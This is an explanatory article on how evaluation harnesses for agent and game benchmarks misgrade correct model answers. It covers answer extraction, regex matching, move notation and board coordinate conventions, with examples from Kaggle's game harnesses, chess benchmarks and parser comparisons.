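# How evaluation harnesses misgrade correct agent play when models use unexpected output formats or coordinate systems

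## How a harness turns a model's text into a graded move

An agent benchmark has an AI model carry out a task over many steps, such as playing a game, operating a desktop or repairing a program, and scores the model on the result. A language model produces only text, so a separate program, the harness, connects it to the environment. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's response, passes an action to the environment and records what happens.

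Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write a harness H wrapped around a model M as H[M]. At step t, the model generates a proposal, yₜ, which the harness turns into an action, aₜ. The environment's next state depends only on its current state and aₜ, not directly on yₜ. A benchmark that grades moves or outcomes therefore grades the harness's interpretation of the model's text, although readers usually credit the score to the model alone.

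Translating a model's text into a move usually causes no grading errors. It goes wrong when the model picks a correct move but writes it in a notation, coordinate system or data structure that the harness's designers did not expect. If the benchmark then marks the move wrong, the result is a false failure.

### One turn of a board game

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs contests in which language models play games against one another, and it publishes instructions for writing the harnesses. Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness* reduces the game-specific code to three functions: `get_legal_moves`, `make_prompt` and `parse_response`. A shared framework handles the call to the model, the retries and the logging. An invented turn of noughts and crosses is enough to show how the parts fit together. X is to move in this position:

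```
X X .
. O O
. . .
```

The top-right square wins at once. If X plays anywhere else except the middle-left square, O completes the middle row and wins.

The environment holds the position and starts the turn by sending the harness a description of it. `get_legal_moves` uses that description to build the legal-move set, the actions that the environment will accept in this position. The set here has five entries, one per empty square, and each pairs an ID number with a string such as "c1".

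Next, `make_prompt` writes the prompt: the rules, the position, the moves so far, the side to play and the answer format. Kaggle tells authors to leave out the list of legal moves, because finding a legal move is part of the challenge in some games (the guide's example is draughts, with its forced captures). The model therefore never sees the exact strings that the harness will compare with its answer, and has to rely on the prompt's explanation of the notation. Suppose the prompt labels the columns a to c and numbers the rows from 1 at the top. After some reasoning, the model ends its response with `{"move": "C1"}`, meaning the top-right square.

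That answer is in JSON, a plain-text format for named fields. The field names, types, order and units that a harness expects make up its schema. Here the schema is a single field called "move" that holds a string. The parser, `parse_response`, first extracts the value "C1" from the last JSON object in the response. It then normalises the value, so that different spellings of one action take a standard form. Kaggle's default ignores capitals and surrounding spaces, so "C1" becomes "c1". An author can add rules for a particular game, such as accepting "b1-c2" where the game writes a capture as "b1xc2". Finally, the parser looks for the result in the legal-move set.

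If the parser finds a match, the framework submits the move and the environment plays it. Otherwise, the model gets a retry, which is another attempt after an illegal or unreadable response. Kaggle's default allows two calls to the model in total. In a game, the rules determine who has won. Benchmarks without such rules need a checker, which is code that compares an answer or a final state with what the task requires. The replay is the stored record of the whole run, including its observations, responses, submitted actions and results.

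Other harnesses work similarly. Game Reasoning Arena's *Prompting System* and *Game Loop & Environment Design* describe a framework in which the agent receives the state, the legal actions and a prompt, then extracts a move from the model's JSON. The framework checks the move against the legal set before computing a reward. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chess harness for Kaggle's own contests, which gives the model the position in a standard one-line code and the full list of moves played. The model must answer in the form "Final Answer: X", where X is a move in ordinary chess notation such as "Nf3". The harness accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing check sign. After an unacceptable move, the model gets three retries, and it loses the game if the last retry fails.

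### Four fates of one good move

Kaggle's parser returns a small record. For board games, the two fields that matter are `legal_action`, which holds the matched string, and `raw_action`, which holds what the model wrote. The winning move at top right has four possible outcomes, but the record can look the same whether the harness reads the move correctly or as a different legal move.

| What the harness does with the answer | `legal_action` | `raw_action` | What follows |
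|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it correctly | c1 | C1 | X takes the top-right square and wins |
| Finds no answer in the text | empty | empty | Retry, with a reminder of the format |
| Reads it as an illegal move | empty | C1 | Retry, with a notice that the move is illegal |
| Reads it as a different legal move | c1 | C1 | X lands on another square and O can win |

If a model writes only "I take the top-right corner", a human opponent would understand the move, but a parser that expects JSON finds none. The turn ends in a parse failure, meaning that the harness extracts no action from the response. Much smaller errors can have the same effect. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that a strict parser can reject a response over a trailing comma or misplaced quotation mark when a permissive one would recover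 it, so identical text can fail under one harness and succeed under another. Sometimes the error comes from the prompt. *Adding Your Own Games to the LLM Game Simulation* reproduces a prompt for a 3-by-3 board that asks for JSON and gives the pattern `{'row': RowNumber, 'column': ColumnNumber}`. Standard JSON does not allow single quotation marks around keys, so a strict parser would reject a response that copied the pattern exactly.

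The other two outcomes can both occur when the model and the harness use different coordinate conventions. A coordinate convention is the choice of origin, axis order, direction, starting index and scale that gives the numbers their meaning. The simulator's prompt gives the row and then the column, counting from 1 at the top left. ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, which documents the grid games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, puts (0,0) at the top left and writes (x, y). On a 3-by-3 board, the numbers 1 and 2 would mean the top-middle square under the simulator's convention and the bottom-middle square under ARC's.

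Suppose that in the noughts-and-crosses game the prompt numbers the rows from the top, but the environment numbers them from the bottom. A Kaggle guide for reviewing existing harnesses lists this mismatch among bugs found in real reviews. The model's "c1", meant as the top-right square, then refers to the bottom-right square. If an O were already there, the harness would reject a winning move as illegal, and the retry message would repeat the move without mentioning row numbers, leaving the model to look for a mistake in its own reading of the board. In the position above, the square is empty, so the environment places an X there and O wins on the next turn. The same bug can therefore cause both rejected and misplaced moves in one game, while moves in the middle row are placed correctly.

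A misplaced X is a substituted move, meaning one that the harness submits although the model did not choose it. Parsers also substitute moves when they guess. When the final answer was missing or illegal, some of Kaggle's harnesses used to search the model's reasoning for anything that looked like a legal move, and they usually found an option the model had considered and rejected. In stored games of Havannah, a connection game on a hexagonal board, Kaggle counted 7,477 such substitutions across 1,481 of 2,008 episodes (74%). On each of these turns, the parser had first extracted an illegal move, and the harness played a different move when it should have given the model a retry. The count therefore does not measure how many good moves were lost. Kaggle's guide now forbids the practice, although its sample tests and checklist still call for it.

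Substituted moves produce no error message because no step compares the action with the model's intention. The legality check establishes only that the string is in the legal-move set, and "c1" is. The environment then correctly executes the legal move, and the episode ends with a normal status. The review guide therefore warns that replays without a single invalid status can still contain moves that a bug made worse. It recommends comparing the answer in the model's recorded response with the action the harness submitted. This comparison exposes a parser that guesses, but it would miss the reversed rows because the response and the submitted action both contain "c1". To notice that error, someone would also have to look at the board and at what the model meant to do there.

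Parse failures and rejected moves are easier to spot, but harnesses often record them in a way that obscures the cause. Kaggle recommends separate retry messages for unreadable answers and illegal moves. The Game Arena chess harness sends the same message for both, saying that the move was not legal, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count both as "rethinks". The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 rethinks per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. Most of these were probably real errors, because only about 10 to 20% of the rethinks in games with many came early, and a parser that could not read a model's notation would normally fail from the opening moves. Still, the total does not show how many of the rejected moves were valid. The same uncertainty applies to the figure in *AutoHarness* (2026), which attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's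 losses in Kaggle's chess competition to illegal moves.

### False failures and other failures

To tell whether the harness or the model caused a failure, you have to compare the model's output with the executed action. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, did this for agents that control a computer with mouse and keyboard. They gave a model a short instruction, such as clicking a coloured square, and compared its output with the action the harness executed and the input the application received. When the output specified scrolling down by five wheel clicks and the harness scrolled up by 600, they attributed the error to the harness. When a model described a triple-click in words but issued a double-click, the error was the model's own, and a benchmark would be right to record a failure.

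Some tasks are impossible for any model, whatever format it answers in. Zhu and colleagues cite BrowseComp, a test of web research that relies on live search. When another team rebuilt it on a frozen copy of the web, they found that a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. If the page needed for a task is gone, a better parser can't fix the result, and the remedy is to repair or drop the task.

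Breaches of a stated format are harder to classify. The simulator's prompt warns that a move in the wrong format counts as invalid and that more than three invalid moves bring disqualification. A harness that penalises a model for ignoring this warning is applying a rule stated in advance. Benchmarks penalise such breaches differently. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, gives zero to any episode with missing or invalid actions. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests agents on personal files, reruns a system whose output it cannot parse but counts a readable wrong answer as a failure. The same model could score quite differently under the two policies. A zero is defensible as a measure of whether a model follows instructions, but it is poor evidence of how well the model plays. It is also hard to defend when the prompt is vague or false, because a model that numbers its rows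 exactly as the prompt describes has followed its instructions.

Even people who set out to label these cases have trouble. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has separate categories for correct content in the wrong file or cell range and for content in the wrong schema. It does not report the schema category separately because its automated judge agreed too poorly with the reference labels (kappa below 0.5, where 0 means no better than chance). *Mingbird* (2026), a study of a harness for small open models, used a script to detect format breakdowns and had a coder check a sample. The two agreed on 20 of 24 cases, but kappa was exactly zero because the coder flagged four breakdowns and the script missed them all. *Mingbird* also notes that a final score alone cannot show whether a failure arose before the model had a chance to produce an answer.

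Separating false failures from real ones matters for AI safety because developers and governments use evaluations to help decide whether a model is fit to release and which safeguards it needs. A false failure makes the model look less capable than it is, so in a test of a dangerous ability it makes the model look safer than it is. METR (2024), a research group that tests models for such abilities, tells evaluators to separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and reflect no real limit, from real ones. Its *autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators who dismiss real failures as spurious will overestimate what a model can do.

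## Extracting the chosen move from the response

Before a harness can check a move, its parser has to find one in the model's text. Models that reason in writing make this awkward, because a response may name half a dozen squares and recommend only one. Take an invented response from a game on a larger board, where letters stand for columns and numbers for rows:

```
a1 is safe, so my first thought is {"move": "a1"}.
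But then b2 cuts me off. e5 threatens two lines at once.
{"move": "e5"}
That also keeps b2 for later.
```

A human opponent would easily see that the model has chosen e5, but a parser needs a rule for extracting the move. Most harnesses use one of four methods.

The prompt can require a JSON field, as in the noughts-and-crosses example. The response in that example contains two JSON objects because the model drafted an answer and then changed it, so the harness author needs a rule for which one counts. The prompt can also ask for a tagged answer, which is a fixed phrase such as "Final Answer:" followed by the move, and the parser takes whatever follows the phrase. If this game had used a tag, the model would have written "Final Answer: a1" and later "Final Answer: e5", and the parser would need the same rule.

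Other parsers search the whole text for anything that looks like a move, using a regular expression, or regex, which is a compact description of a set of strings. The regex `[a-z][0-9]` matches any lower-case letter followed by a digit. In this response it matches six times: a1, a1, b2, e5, e5 and b2.

| Method | Move extracted by a first-match rule | Move extracted by a last-match rule |
|---|---|---|
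| JSON field | a1 | e5 |
| Tagged answer | a1 | e5 |
| Regex over the whole response | a1 | b2 |

The remaining method asks a second language model to report the answer in the response. A competent model would return e5 here without any rule about first or last matches, but the harness then depends on that model to interpret the response correctly.

### First matches, last matches and stray coordinates

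Taking the first match fails because models tend to list their options before they choose. Kaggle's guide for reviewers identifies this same defect in parsers that take the first JSON object, the first tag or the first coordinate, and in parsers that loop through a list of legal moves and return the first one that occurs anywhere in the response. With the looping parsers, the order of the list decides the move, so an alphabetical list would return a1 here even if the model had mentioned it only to dismiss it.

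Python's `find` and `rfind` differ by one letter, but `find` returns the first occurrence of a phrase and `rfind` returns the last. The Game Arena chess harness uses `rfind` for its "Final Answer:" tag, and Kaggle warns that authors who move a game to Kaggle's own framework can lose this behaviour without noticing. The harness would then extract a different move from the same response.

Kaggle addresses this by taking the last answer, but only where the answer has a fixed structure. For JSON, its shared function can also require a particular field, so that it skips unrelated objects in the reasoning. Taking the last match does not solve the problem in free prose, because the invented response ends with a remark about b2, and a parser that searched backwards through the whole text would extract b2 as the move.

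Most coordinates in a response aren't moves the model is considering. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) compared a coordinate-matching parser with human annotation of models' reasoning about a board game. The parser found 97% of the coordinates that the annotators had marked as moves under consideration, but it extracted 18.1 coordinates per response where the annotators had marked 6.3. Much of the surplus came from models describing the board, in sentences such as "White has a piece at (1,3)." A regex can't tell a description from a plan, and only one of the moves under consideration is the chosen move.

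Some matches are not coordinates in any sense. Suppose an author wants to accept "e 5" as well as "e5" and allows white space between the letter and the digit, with the regex `[a-z]\s*[0-9]`. The `\s` part also matches line breaks. If the model copies the board into its response, the text contains something like this:

```
  a b c d e f
1 . . . . . .
```

The pattern matches the "f" at the end of the header, the line break and the "1" at the start of the next line, so the parser extracts "f1". If that square is empty, the move is legal and the harness plays it. Kaggle's reviewers found this error in stored games of dark hex, a connection game in which players can't see all of their opponent's stones. The fix is to allow only spaces and tabs in the gap between the letter and the number, or no gap at all.

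A pattern that ignores word boundaries has a similar weakness. For example, `[a-z][0-9]` matches the last two characters of "phase5" and yields e5. In the invented game, e5 would happen to be the right move, so the bug would go unnoticed until a turn when the model chose a different one. Such a pattern can also match a short move inside a longer one, such as "a1" in "a10" on a board with ten rows.

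The same mistake occurs outside games. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) extracts multiple-choice answers with a series of regexes, followed by a second model. The last regex takes the letter that follows the word "answer" or "correct", without checking that the letter stands alone. As printed, it would extract "i" from "My answer is B". The second model's result overrides the regex result, so this error would matter only when the second model returned no result.

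### What Kaggle found in its own parsers

Kaggle's reviewers measured some of these faults by searching the replays of finished games. Three counts in their catalogue concern extraction.

| Fault | Game | Count | The model's own final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser takes the first JSON object | Lines of Action | 132 of about 155,000 turns | Came in a later object, which the parser ignored |
| Parser takes the first coordinate in the prose | Dark hex | 13 turns in 10 episodes | Came later in the prose |
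| Parser searches the prose after an illegal answer | Havannah | 7,477 times, in 1,481 of 2,008 episodes | Was illegal |

In Lines of Action, a game in which players try to connect their pieces, the parser discarded models' final answers when they had revised an earlier one. If the later answer was a good legal move, discarding it made the benchmark understate the model's play. The parser made this error in fewer than one turn in a thousand. But the same faulty code was in all 18 harnesses that Kaggle had built on the game library OpenSpiel, and in a separate word game, so a model that revises its answers more often would have lost more of its final answers. Kaggle looks for the fault by comparing the first and last JSON answers in a turn. This comparison shows that the answers differed, but not whether the later one was better or whether the error changed the result of any game.

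The dark hex count is even smaller, at 13 turns, and there is no total number of turns to compare it with. It comes from a fallback that searched the prose after the search for a structured answer. Some of the 13 turns may have involved a missing answer and others an illegal one.

The Havannah count differs in kind as well as size because it counts substituted moves, and the parser rejected no correct moves. Kaggle gives the example of a model that writes "I considered g8 but went with h8". If h8 is illegal, the fallback finds g8 in the same sentence and plays it. The affected episodes averaged about five such substitutions each, and every model in the data was affected.

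It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the scores. A substituted move could be one the model had rejected for good reason, and the model's history on the next turn would then include a move it never chose. But the fallback also kept a model in the game when it repeatedly proposed illegal moves, which might have led to a forfeit under a stricter harness. Scores from those episodes therefore reflect both the model's play and the parser's substitutions, and they could be too high for a weak model or too low for a strong one.

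The fallback could also submit a move when a response contained no structured answer. In Kaggle's example, a model's response breaks off after "food is to my right, I'll go", and the parser finds the word "right" and submits it. Kaggle found fallbacks of this general type in 17 harnesses according to its review guide, but 12 according to its guide for authors.

### The same responses under different parsers

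Replay counts show how often a fault occurs, but not how much a score depends on the choice of parser. That effect is hard to isolate because two evaluations of the same model usually differ in their prompts and settings as well. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, separates these effects by changing one part at a time. It scores the original responses with the benchmark's own rule and again with a plain regex, so any difference between the two scores must come from extraction and scoring. It then applies the same regex to responses from a standardised prompt, which isolates the effect of generation. Finally, a judge model rescores those responses.

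Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the simplest version of such a test. Verma had the model Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set once, froze the responses, and scored the identical text with three parsers:

- A parser that took the last number anywhere in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%.
- A strict parser that accepted only a number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%.
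- A loose parser that looked for phrases such as "answer is", or for a closing equals sign, before it fell back on the last number gave 54.59%.

The strict parser extracted 33 fewer correct answers than the last-number rule, because some responses didn't put the final value directly after the marker. It still came within three points of the best result. The loose parser, whose extra patterns may have been meant to make it more forgiving, extracted 472 fewer correct answers than the last-number rule. In some of those responses, it picked up an intermediate step of the working.

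The winning method, taking the last number anywhere in the response, suits mathematics because a worked solution usually ends with its result. Kaggle's advice against searching through prose still applies to games, because a discussion of a board position compares rival moves and may return to a rejected one at the end. Extraction errors are also easier for a parser's author to notice in GSM8K, where each problem has a reference answer and extracting the wrong number almost always lowers the score. In a game, nearly any coordinate on an open board is a legal move, so the harness accepts a wrong extraction as readily as a right one.

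The damage from a strict parser also varies greatly between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and compared a regex parser with a large judge model. The judge agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On mathematics with free-form answers, responses that the parser couldn't read lowered measured accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points for Llama-3 8B, but by 29.0 points for Llama-3 70B. More than 60% of the 70B model's responses in that category were unreadable to the parser.

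Those two figures for the 70B model also show why a parse-failure rate is a poor estimate of false failures. More than 60% of responses were unreadable but the loss was 29 points, so fewer than half of the unreadable responses contained a correct answer. The others would have counted as wrong under any parser. Readable answers can also be misgraded. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, but parse failures explain only 0.5 points of that loss. The rest arose when the scorer compared the extracted text with the reference.

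*ChessArena* (2025), a chess benchmark, gives more direct evidence about unreadable moves because it counts unreadable responses separately from illegal moves, though it does not compare parsers. In its Standard mode, without a list of legal moves in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 had a parse-failure rate of 51.1% and an illegal-move rate of only 1.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did receive the list, had rates of 31.8% and 0.5%. When the harness could read a move from o3, the move was legal about 97% of the time. These figures do not show how many good moves the harness discarded. o3's parse-failure rate fell to 7.4% in another mode of the same benchmark, so the failures depended on the mode as well as the model's style.

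One possible explanation is that the responses ended before the model gave an answer. Harnesses cap the length of a response, and a reasoning model can use all of it on reasoning. Verma saw this with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode under a cap of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models generate). Every response hit the cap, and the average answer length was zero. No parser can recover a move from such a response. The harness may still be at fault, because its author chose the cap, but the fix is to raise the cap.

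### How forgiving a parser should be

Making a parser more tolerant helps it catch answers in unexpected formats, but also makes it more likely to extract answers the model did not give. Kaggle's guide for authors is inconsistent about how tolerant a parser should be. It recommends replacing prose searches with a shared function, `parse_json_action`, which accepts only the last JSON answer. Yet the checklist at the end of the guide calls for a parser that tries a fenced JSON block, then bare JSON, then a text scan. One of its sample tests requires the parser to return e5 from the response "I'll play at e5 because it controls the center.", so a parser that follows the main instructions will fail it.

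The review guide contains the same conflict. One entry in its catalogue lists a parser without a fallback as a bug and prescribes a prose scan, while another instructs reviewers to remove any second scan. Both entries address real problems, but opposite ones. The first is for a model that breaks the format by adding commentary inside its JSON block, and the second is for the substitutions in Havannah.

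The sample test is also the best argument for a tolerant parser. Its response names one square and clearly chooses it, and a strict parser would use one of the model's two calls to ask for JSON. But code that accepts this response would also act on "e5 loses a piece, so I need something else". An author could try to write patterns that separate the two, but the loose parser in Verma's experiment was such an attempt, and it lost more than a third of the score.

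A malformed answer may also be more likely to be wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system asks a model for one move at a time and keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. It discards malformed responses instead of repairing them, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong may have got the reasoning wrong too. Compared with using a parser that repaired such responses, discarding them reduced correlated errors, in which several samples make the same mistake and voting can't remove it.

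The finding supports strictness for a system that can always draw another sample, but it applies less well to a benchmark that allows two calls and counts a failure against the model. Meyerson and colleagues also wanted the most reliable move available, whereas a benchmark is meant to measure how well a particular model plays. Leaving out the model's muddled turns would change what the benchmark measures.

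Better extraction does not always change the result. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of the Korean responses of a small model, Gemma-3-4B-It, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. The study then improved its Korean extraction rules and rescored all responses, but the rankings by category barely changed. The responses it still could not parse contained irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer.

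For games, it is better to be strict about where the answer appears, provided that the harness asks again after a parse failure. The model can then recover on its next attempt, whereas if the harness extracts the wrong move, nobody corrects it once the environment has played it. The case for strictness is weaker without retries, because every missed answer is recorded as a failure. A harness that is strict about location can still be lenient about spelling. Kaggle's recommended function, for example, ignores the prose but normalises what it finds in the JSON field.

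### A second model as reader

A language model can recognise answers in formats that a regex's author did not anticipate. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared regex extraction, a judge model and human grading on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For Qwen-3-32B, the regex gave an accuracy of 79%, the judge 84% and the human graders 85%. For Gemma-3-27B, all three gave 80%. The regex missed correct answers from Qwen in formats it did not cover, such as bold, italic or boxed text, and so wrongly ranked Qwen below Gemma.

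The reader may supply its own answer instead of extracting one from the response. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, the reader receives the question along with the response and has to reply with a letter. If the response gives no clear answer, nothing in that setup stops the reader from solving the question itself. A reader in a game could similarly choose a move itself if the harness showed it the position and the legal moves.

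MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a design that guards against this. MedVision tests whether models can take measurements from medical images, and its published scores count only answers that a regex finds inside `<answer>` tags. A second model later reads every response without seeing the image or the correct value, and it must quote the sentence containing the answer. The pipeline then locates that quotation in the original response and takes the digits from there, so a number that the first model never wrote can't enter the results. The second model can add an answer that the regex missed but can't change one that the regex found.

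Across 18 models, the strict parser extracted an answer from 77.0% of 43,938 responses about tumours and lesions. With the second reader, that share rose to 89.7%. It rose from 73.8% to 90.1% for angles and distances, and from 93.4% to 98.4% for detection. Llama-3.2-11B had the highest share of rejected responses on tumours and lesions, and its extraction rate there rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. Most of the rejected responses in each task therefore contained an answer, though these percentages don't measure whether the answers were correct.

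Rereading the full set took about 13 hours on two high-end graphics processors. MedVision warns that the reader's output varies from run to run, even on identical hardware with random sampling turned off, so it treats the saved output as the official record. Live games are harder because the harness must commit to one reading before the next turn, whereas a benchmark can reread stored answers later and publish both sets of scores. If a rerun produced a different reading, it would also lead to a different game.

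Google DeepMind's Game Arena code offers both approaches, with a rule-based parser and a second model for players that don't follow the requested format. With either approach, a perfectly extracted move can still be ambiguous. In chess, "Nd2" doesn't specify which knight to move when two can reach that square. The harness then picks one of the possible moves at random, so with two candidates it has an even chance of moving the wrong knight.

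## Move notation and board coordinates

After the parser extracts an answer, the harness must match it to a legal move. In chess, the same move can be written in several ways. Moving White's knight from g1 to f3 is "Nf3" in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which gives the piece and its destination. Chess programs exchange the same move as "g1f3" in UCI notation, which gives the starting square and the destination. A person might write "knight to f3". Normalisation has to map all three to the same legal move without merging answers that mean different moves.

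### From text to one legal move

The simplest method cleans up the model's string and looks for it in the set of legal moves. Kaggle's default matcher does this, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. It would not match "g1f3" or "knight to f3" to "Nf3".

A more capable method treats the answer as a set of conditions and filters the legal moves with them. Of White's 20 legal moves at the start of a game, four move a knight, and only one of those ends on f3. Giving the squares g1 and f3 identifies the same move. If exactly one move meets the conditions, the harness can submit it. If none does, the answer is illegal, and if several do, it is ambiguous.

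python-chess, an open-source chess library, reads SAN against the current position and raises separate errors for invalid notation, illegal moves and ambiguous moves. It accepts answers with more detail than necessary, such as "Ng1f3", and some common slips. chessops, another chess library, treats the symbols for check and checkmate as optional. Plain English takes more work. *SAN phrases*, a small program that converts phrases to SAN with the help of the board, has so many special cases that its author calls the code "a great big bowl of spaghetti".

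A model could lose a game by leaving out an optional symbol. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reprint a Game Arena prompt from a chess endgame in which Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5, and White has only a king on h3. Black can give checkmate by moving the rook to h5. In full SAN this move is written "Rh5#", with "#" marking checkmate. A harness that required an exact string match would reject "Rh5", even though it is the winning move. Game Arena's harness ignores missing check and checkmate symbols, so it would accept the answer.

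The harness also has to normalise answers before comparing them. Google DeepMind's Game Arena code offers majority voting, in which the harness sends the model the same prompt several times and plays the most frequent move. Suppose five responses in this endgame are "Rh5#", "Rh5", "f5h5", "Kf2" and "Kf2". The first three are the same checkmating move, but a count of the raw strings would select Kf2. Game Arena parses each response before counting, which avoids the problem as long as the parser maps all three spellings to one move.

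An answer such as "Nd2" can match two legal moves even when the harness reads it correctly. Full SAN avoids this by adding the knight's starting column, as in "Nbd2" or "Nfd2". When the column is missing, python-chess rejects the move, whereas Game Arena's harness guesses which one to play and doesn't alert the model to the ambiguity. Rejecting the move uses up a retry, and Game Arena's retry message would wrongly describe the move as illegal, although both readings are legal. It would be better to reject the answer and ask which knight to move, which is easy with python-chess because it raises a separate error for ambiguous moves.

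Guessing is safer when one reading is far more likely. A pawn that reaches the last row can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and "e8" alone doesn't specify which. *SAN phrases* raises an error if the piece is missing. A harness that defaulted to a queen would usually be right, but it would occasionally promote to a queen when the model had intended a knight for good reason.

Poker bets can be ambiguous too, since "raise 6" could mean raising by 6 or to 6. The hand histories in Game Arena's poker prompts use lines such as "raises 4 to 6", which give both numbers. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted this format from the PokerStars website because it is unambiguous and probably common in models' training data.

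### Stripping too much

A parsing rule that removes too many characters can turn one legal move into another. Removing the first letter from the knight move "Nf3" leaves "f3", a pawn move that is also legal at the start of the game. A parser that keeps only a column letter and a row number would play the pawn move when a model chose the knight move.

Capitals also matter in chess. After 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.Bd2 Bxc3, White can recapture with the bishop, written "Bxc3", or with the pawn on the b-file, written "bxc3". A chess harness that relied on Kaggle's default matcher could not distinguish these moves, so its author would have to write a custom rule.

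Kaggle's catalogue of harness bugs includes over-aggressive normalisation, with the example of a parser that strips the "x" that marks a capture in SAN. The x is mostly redundant, because the board shows whether the destination holds an enemy piece. Stripping it causes errors when the harness does so for the model's answer but not for the legal moves. "Bxc3" then becomes "Bc3", which matches none of the legal moves, and the harness rejects a correct move that the model wrote exactly as the prompt required.

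Kaggle fixes this by removing only the characters on a list. Listing the characters to keep instead would delete any valid character left off the list. For example, keeping only column letters, row numbers and piece letters would delete all of "O-O" and "O-O-O", the SAN for castling kingside and queenside.

Kaggle suggests finding such bugs by comparing representative legal moves before and after normalisation. An author can also check that no two legal moves in a position normalise to the same string. This check has to cover many positions, because a rule may cause clashes in only some of them. For example, ignoring capitals causes no clash among White's 20 opening moves, but "Bxc3" and "bxc3" clash when a bishop and a b-pawn can both capture on c3.

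Sometimes the environment uses the unexpected notation. In the sample tests in Kaggle's guide for authors, the legal-move set contains "B e5" for a black stone at e5, while the model answers "e5". A rule that ignored only capitalization and surrounding spaces would reject this answer. The guide also gives the sample backgammon answer "24/23 24/22", which moves one piece one point and another two points. A model could reasonably write the two halves in the other order, but the default matcher would then reject the move unless the environment listed both orders.

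### An answer key with one right move

Misreading a correct move matters more in a puzzle with a single right answer than in a full game, where the misread move may be no worse than the one the model chose. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best next move. The model submits its move through a tool, so the harness doesn't have to search for it in a long response. Epoch AI then converts the submission to the game's standard notation and compares it with the answer key.

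If the harness can't extract a valid move, the model gets no credit and the puzzle counts as unanswered. An illegal move counts as incorrect. Counting unanswered puzzles separately is useful because it sets an upper limit on how many correct answers the harness could have lost by failing to read them. The incorrect answers are harder to interpret because they could include bad moves, illegal moves and good moves that normalisation turned into something else. If normalisation errors changed the score, they would almost always lower it, since they would rarely turn a wrong move into the one right answer.

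Outsiders can't check how often this happens. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret and does not publish the prompt, example positions or transcripts, so that developers can't prepare for the benchmark. This is sensible, but readers have to trust the normalisation. Publishing separate totals for unanswered puzzles and illegal moves would help and would reveal almost nothing about the game.

### Sixteen readings of one pair of numbers

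Chess squares have standard names, so "e5" has only one meaning, but there is no such standard for number pairs. On a square board, the meaning of a pair depends on whether the column or the row comes first, whether columns count from the left or the right, and whether rows count from the top or the bottom. These choices give eight readings, which correspond to the board's eight rotations and reflections, including the one that leaves it unchanged. python-chess has a function for each of the other seven. Counting can also start from 0 or 1, which brings the total to sixteen readings.

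The table shows where the pair (1,3) lands on a 9-by-9 board under each reading. It always numbers columns from the left and rows from the top, starting at 1.

| First number | Second number | Cell if counting starts at 0 | Cell if counting starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column from left | Row from top | column 2, row 4 | column 1, row 3 |
| Column from left | Row from bottom | column 2, row 6 | column 1, row 7 |
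| Column from right | Row from top | column 8, row 4 | column 9, row 3 |
| Column from right | Row from bottom | column 8, row 6 | column 9, row 7 |
| Row from top | Column from left | column 4, row 2 | column 3, row 1 |
| Row from bottom | Column from left | column 4, row 8 | column 3, row 9 |
| Row from top | Column from right | column 6, row 2 | column 7, row 1 |
| Row from bottom | Column from right | column 6, row 8 | column 7, row 9 |

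Each of the sixteen readings puts (1,3) on a different cell, so playing that move once on an empty board is enough to show which reading an environment uses. The centre would be a poor choice because (5,5), counted from 1, is the same cell in all eight orientations.

Board coordinates follow different conventions. Programmers usually number rows from the top, but graphs and chessboards are numbered from the bottom. Shogi players number the columns of their 9-by-9 board from right to left. Go players label columns with letters but skip I, so the ninth column is J. A harness that followed the full alphabet would treat J as the tenth column.

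### What a bounds check misses

Many harnesses check that a coordinate lies on the board, but this check doesn't catch most misreadings caused by a wrong convention. If the model and the harness use different axis orders, the harness reads (a,b) as (b,a). On a square board, the swapped coordinate is always valid because both numbers are still in range. Only cells on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, stay in place. On a 9-by-9 board, the other 72 of 81 cells end up in the wrong place and still pass the check.

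A reversed numbering direction is just as hard to catch. If the harness numbers the rows from the wrong end, the coordinates of every cell outside the middle row point to the wrong cell, again 72 of 81. A chessboard has no middle row, so all 64 squares would be wrong.

If the model and the harness start counting from different numbers, the model's coordinates sometimes fall outside the board. Suppose the model counts from 1 and the harness counts from 0 on an n×n board. The model uses the numbers 1 to n, but the harness accepts only 0 to n−1, so it rejects any pair that contains n. These pairs are the model's coordinates for the last row and last column, which have n cells each and share a corner, so the harness rejects moves to 2n−1 of the n² cells.

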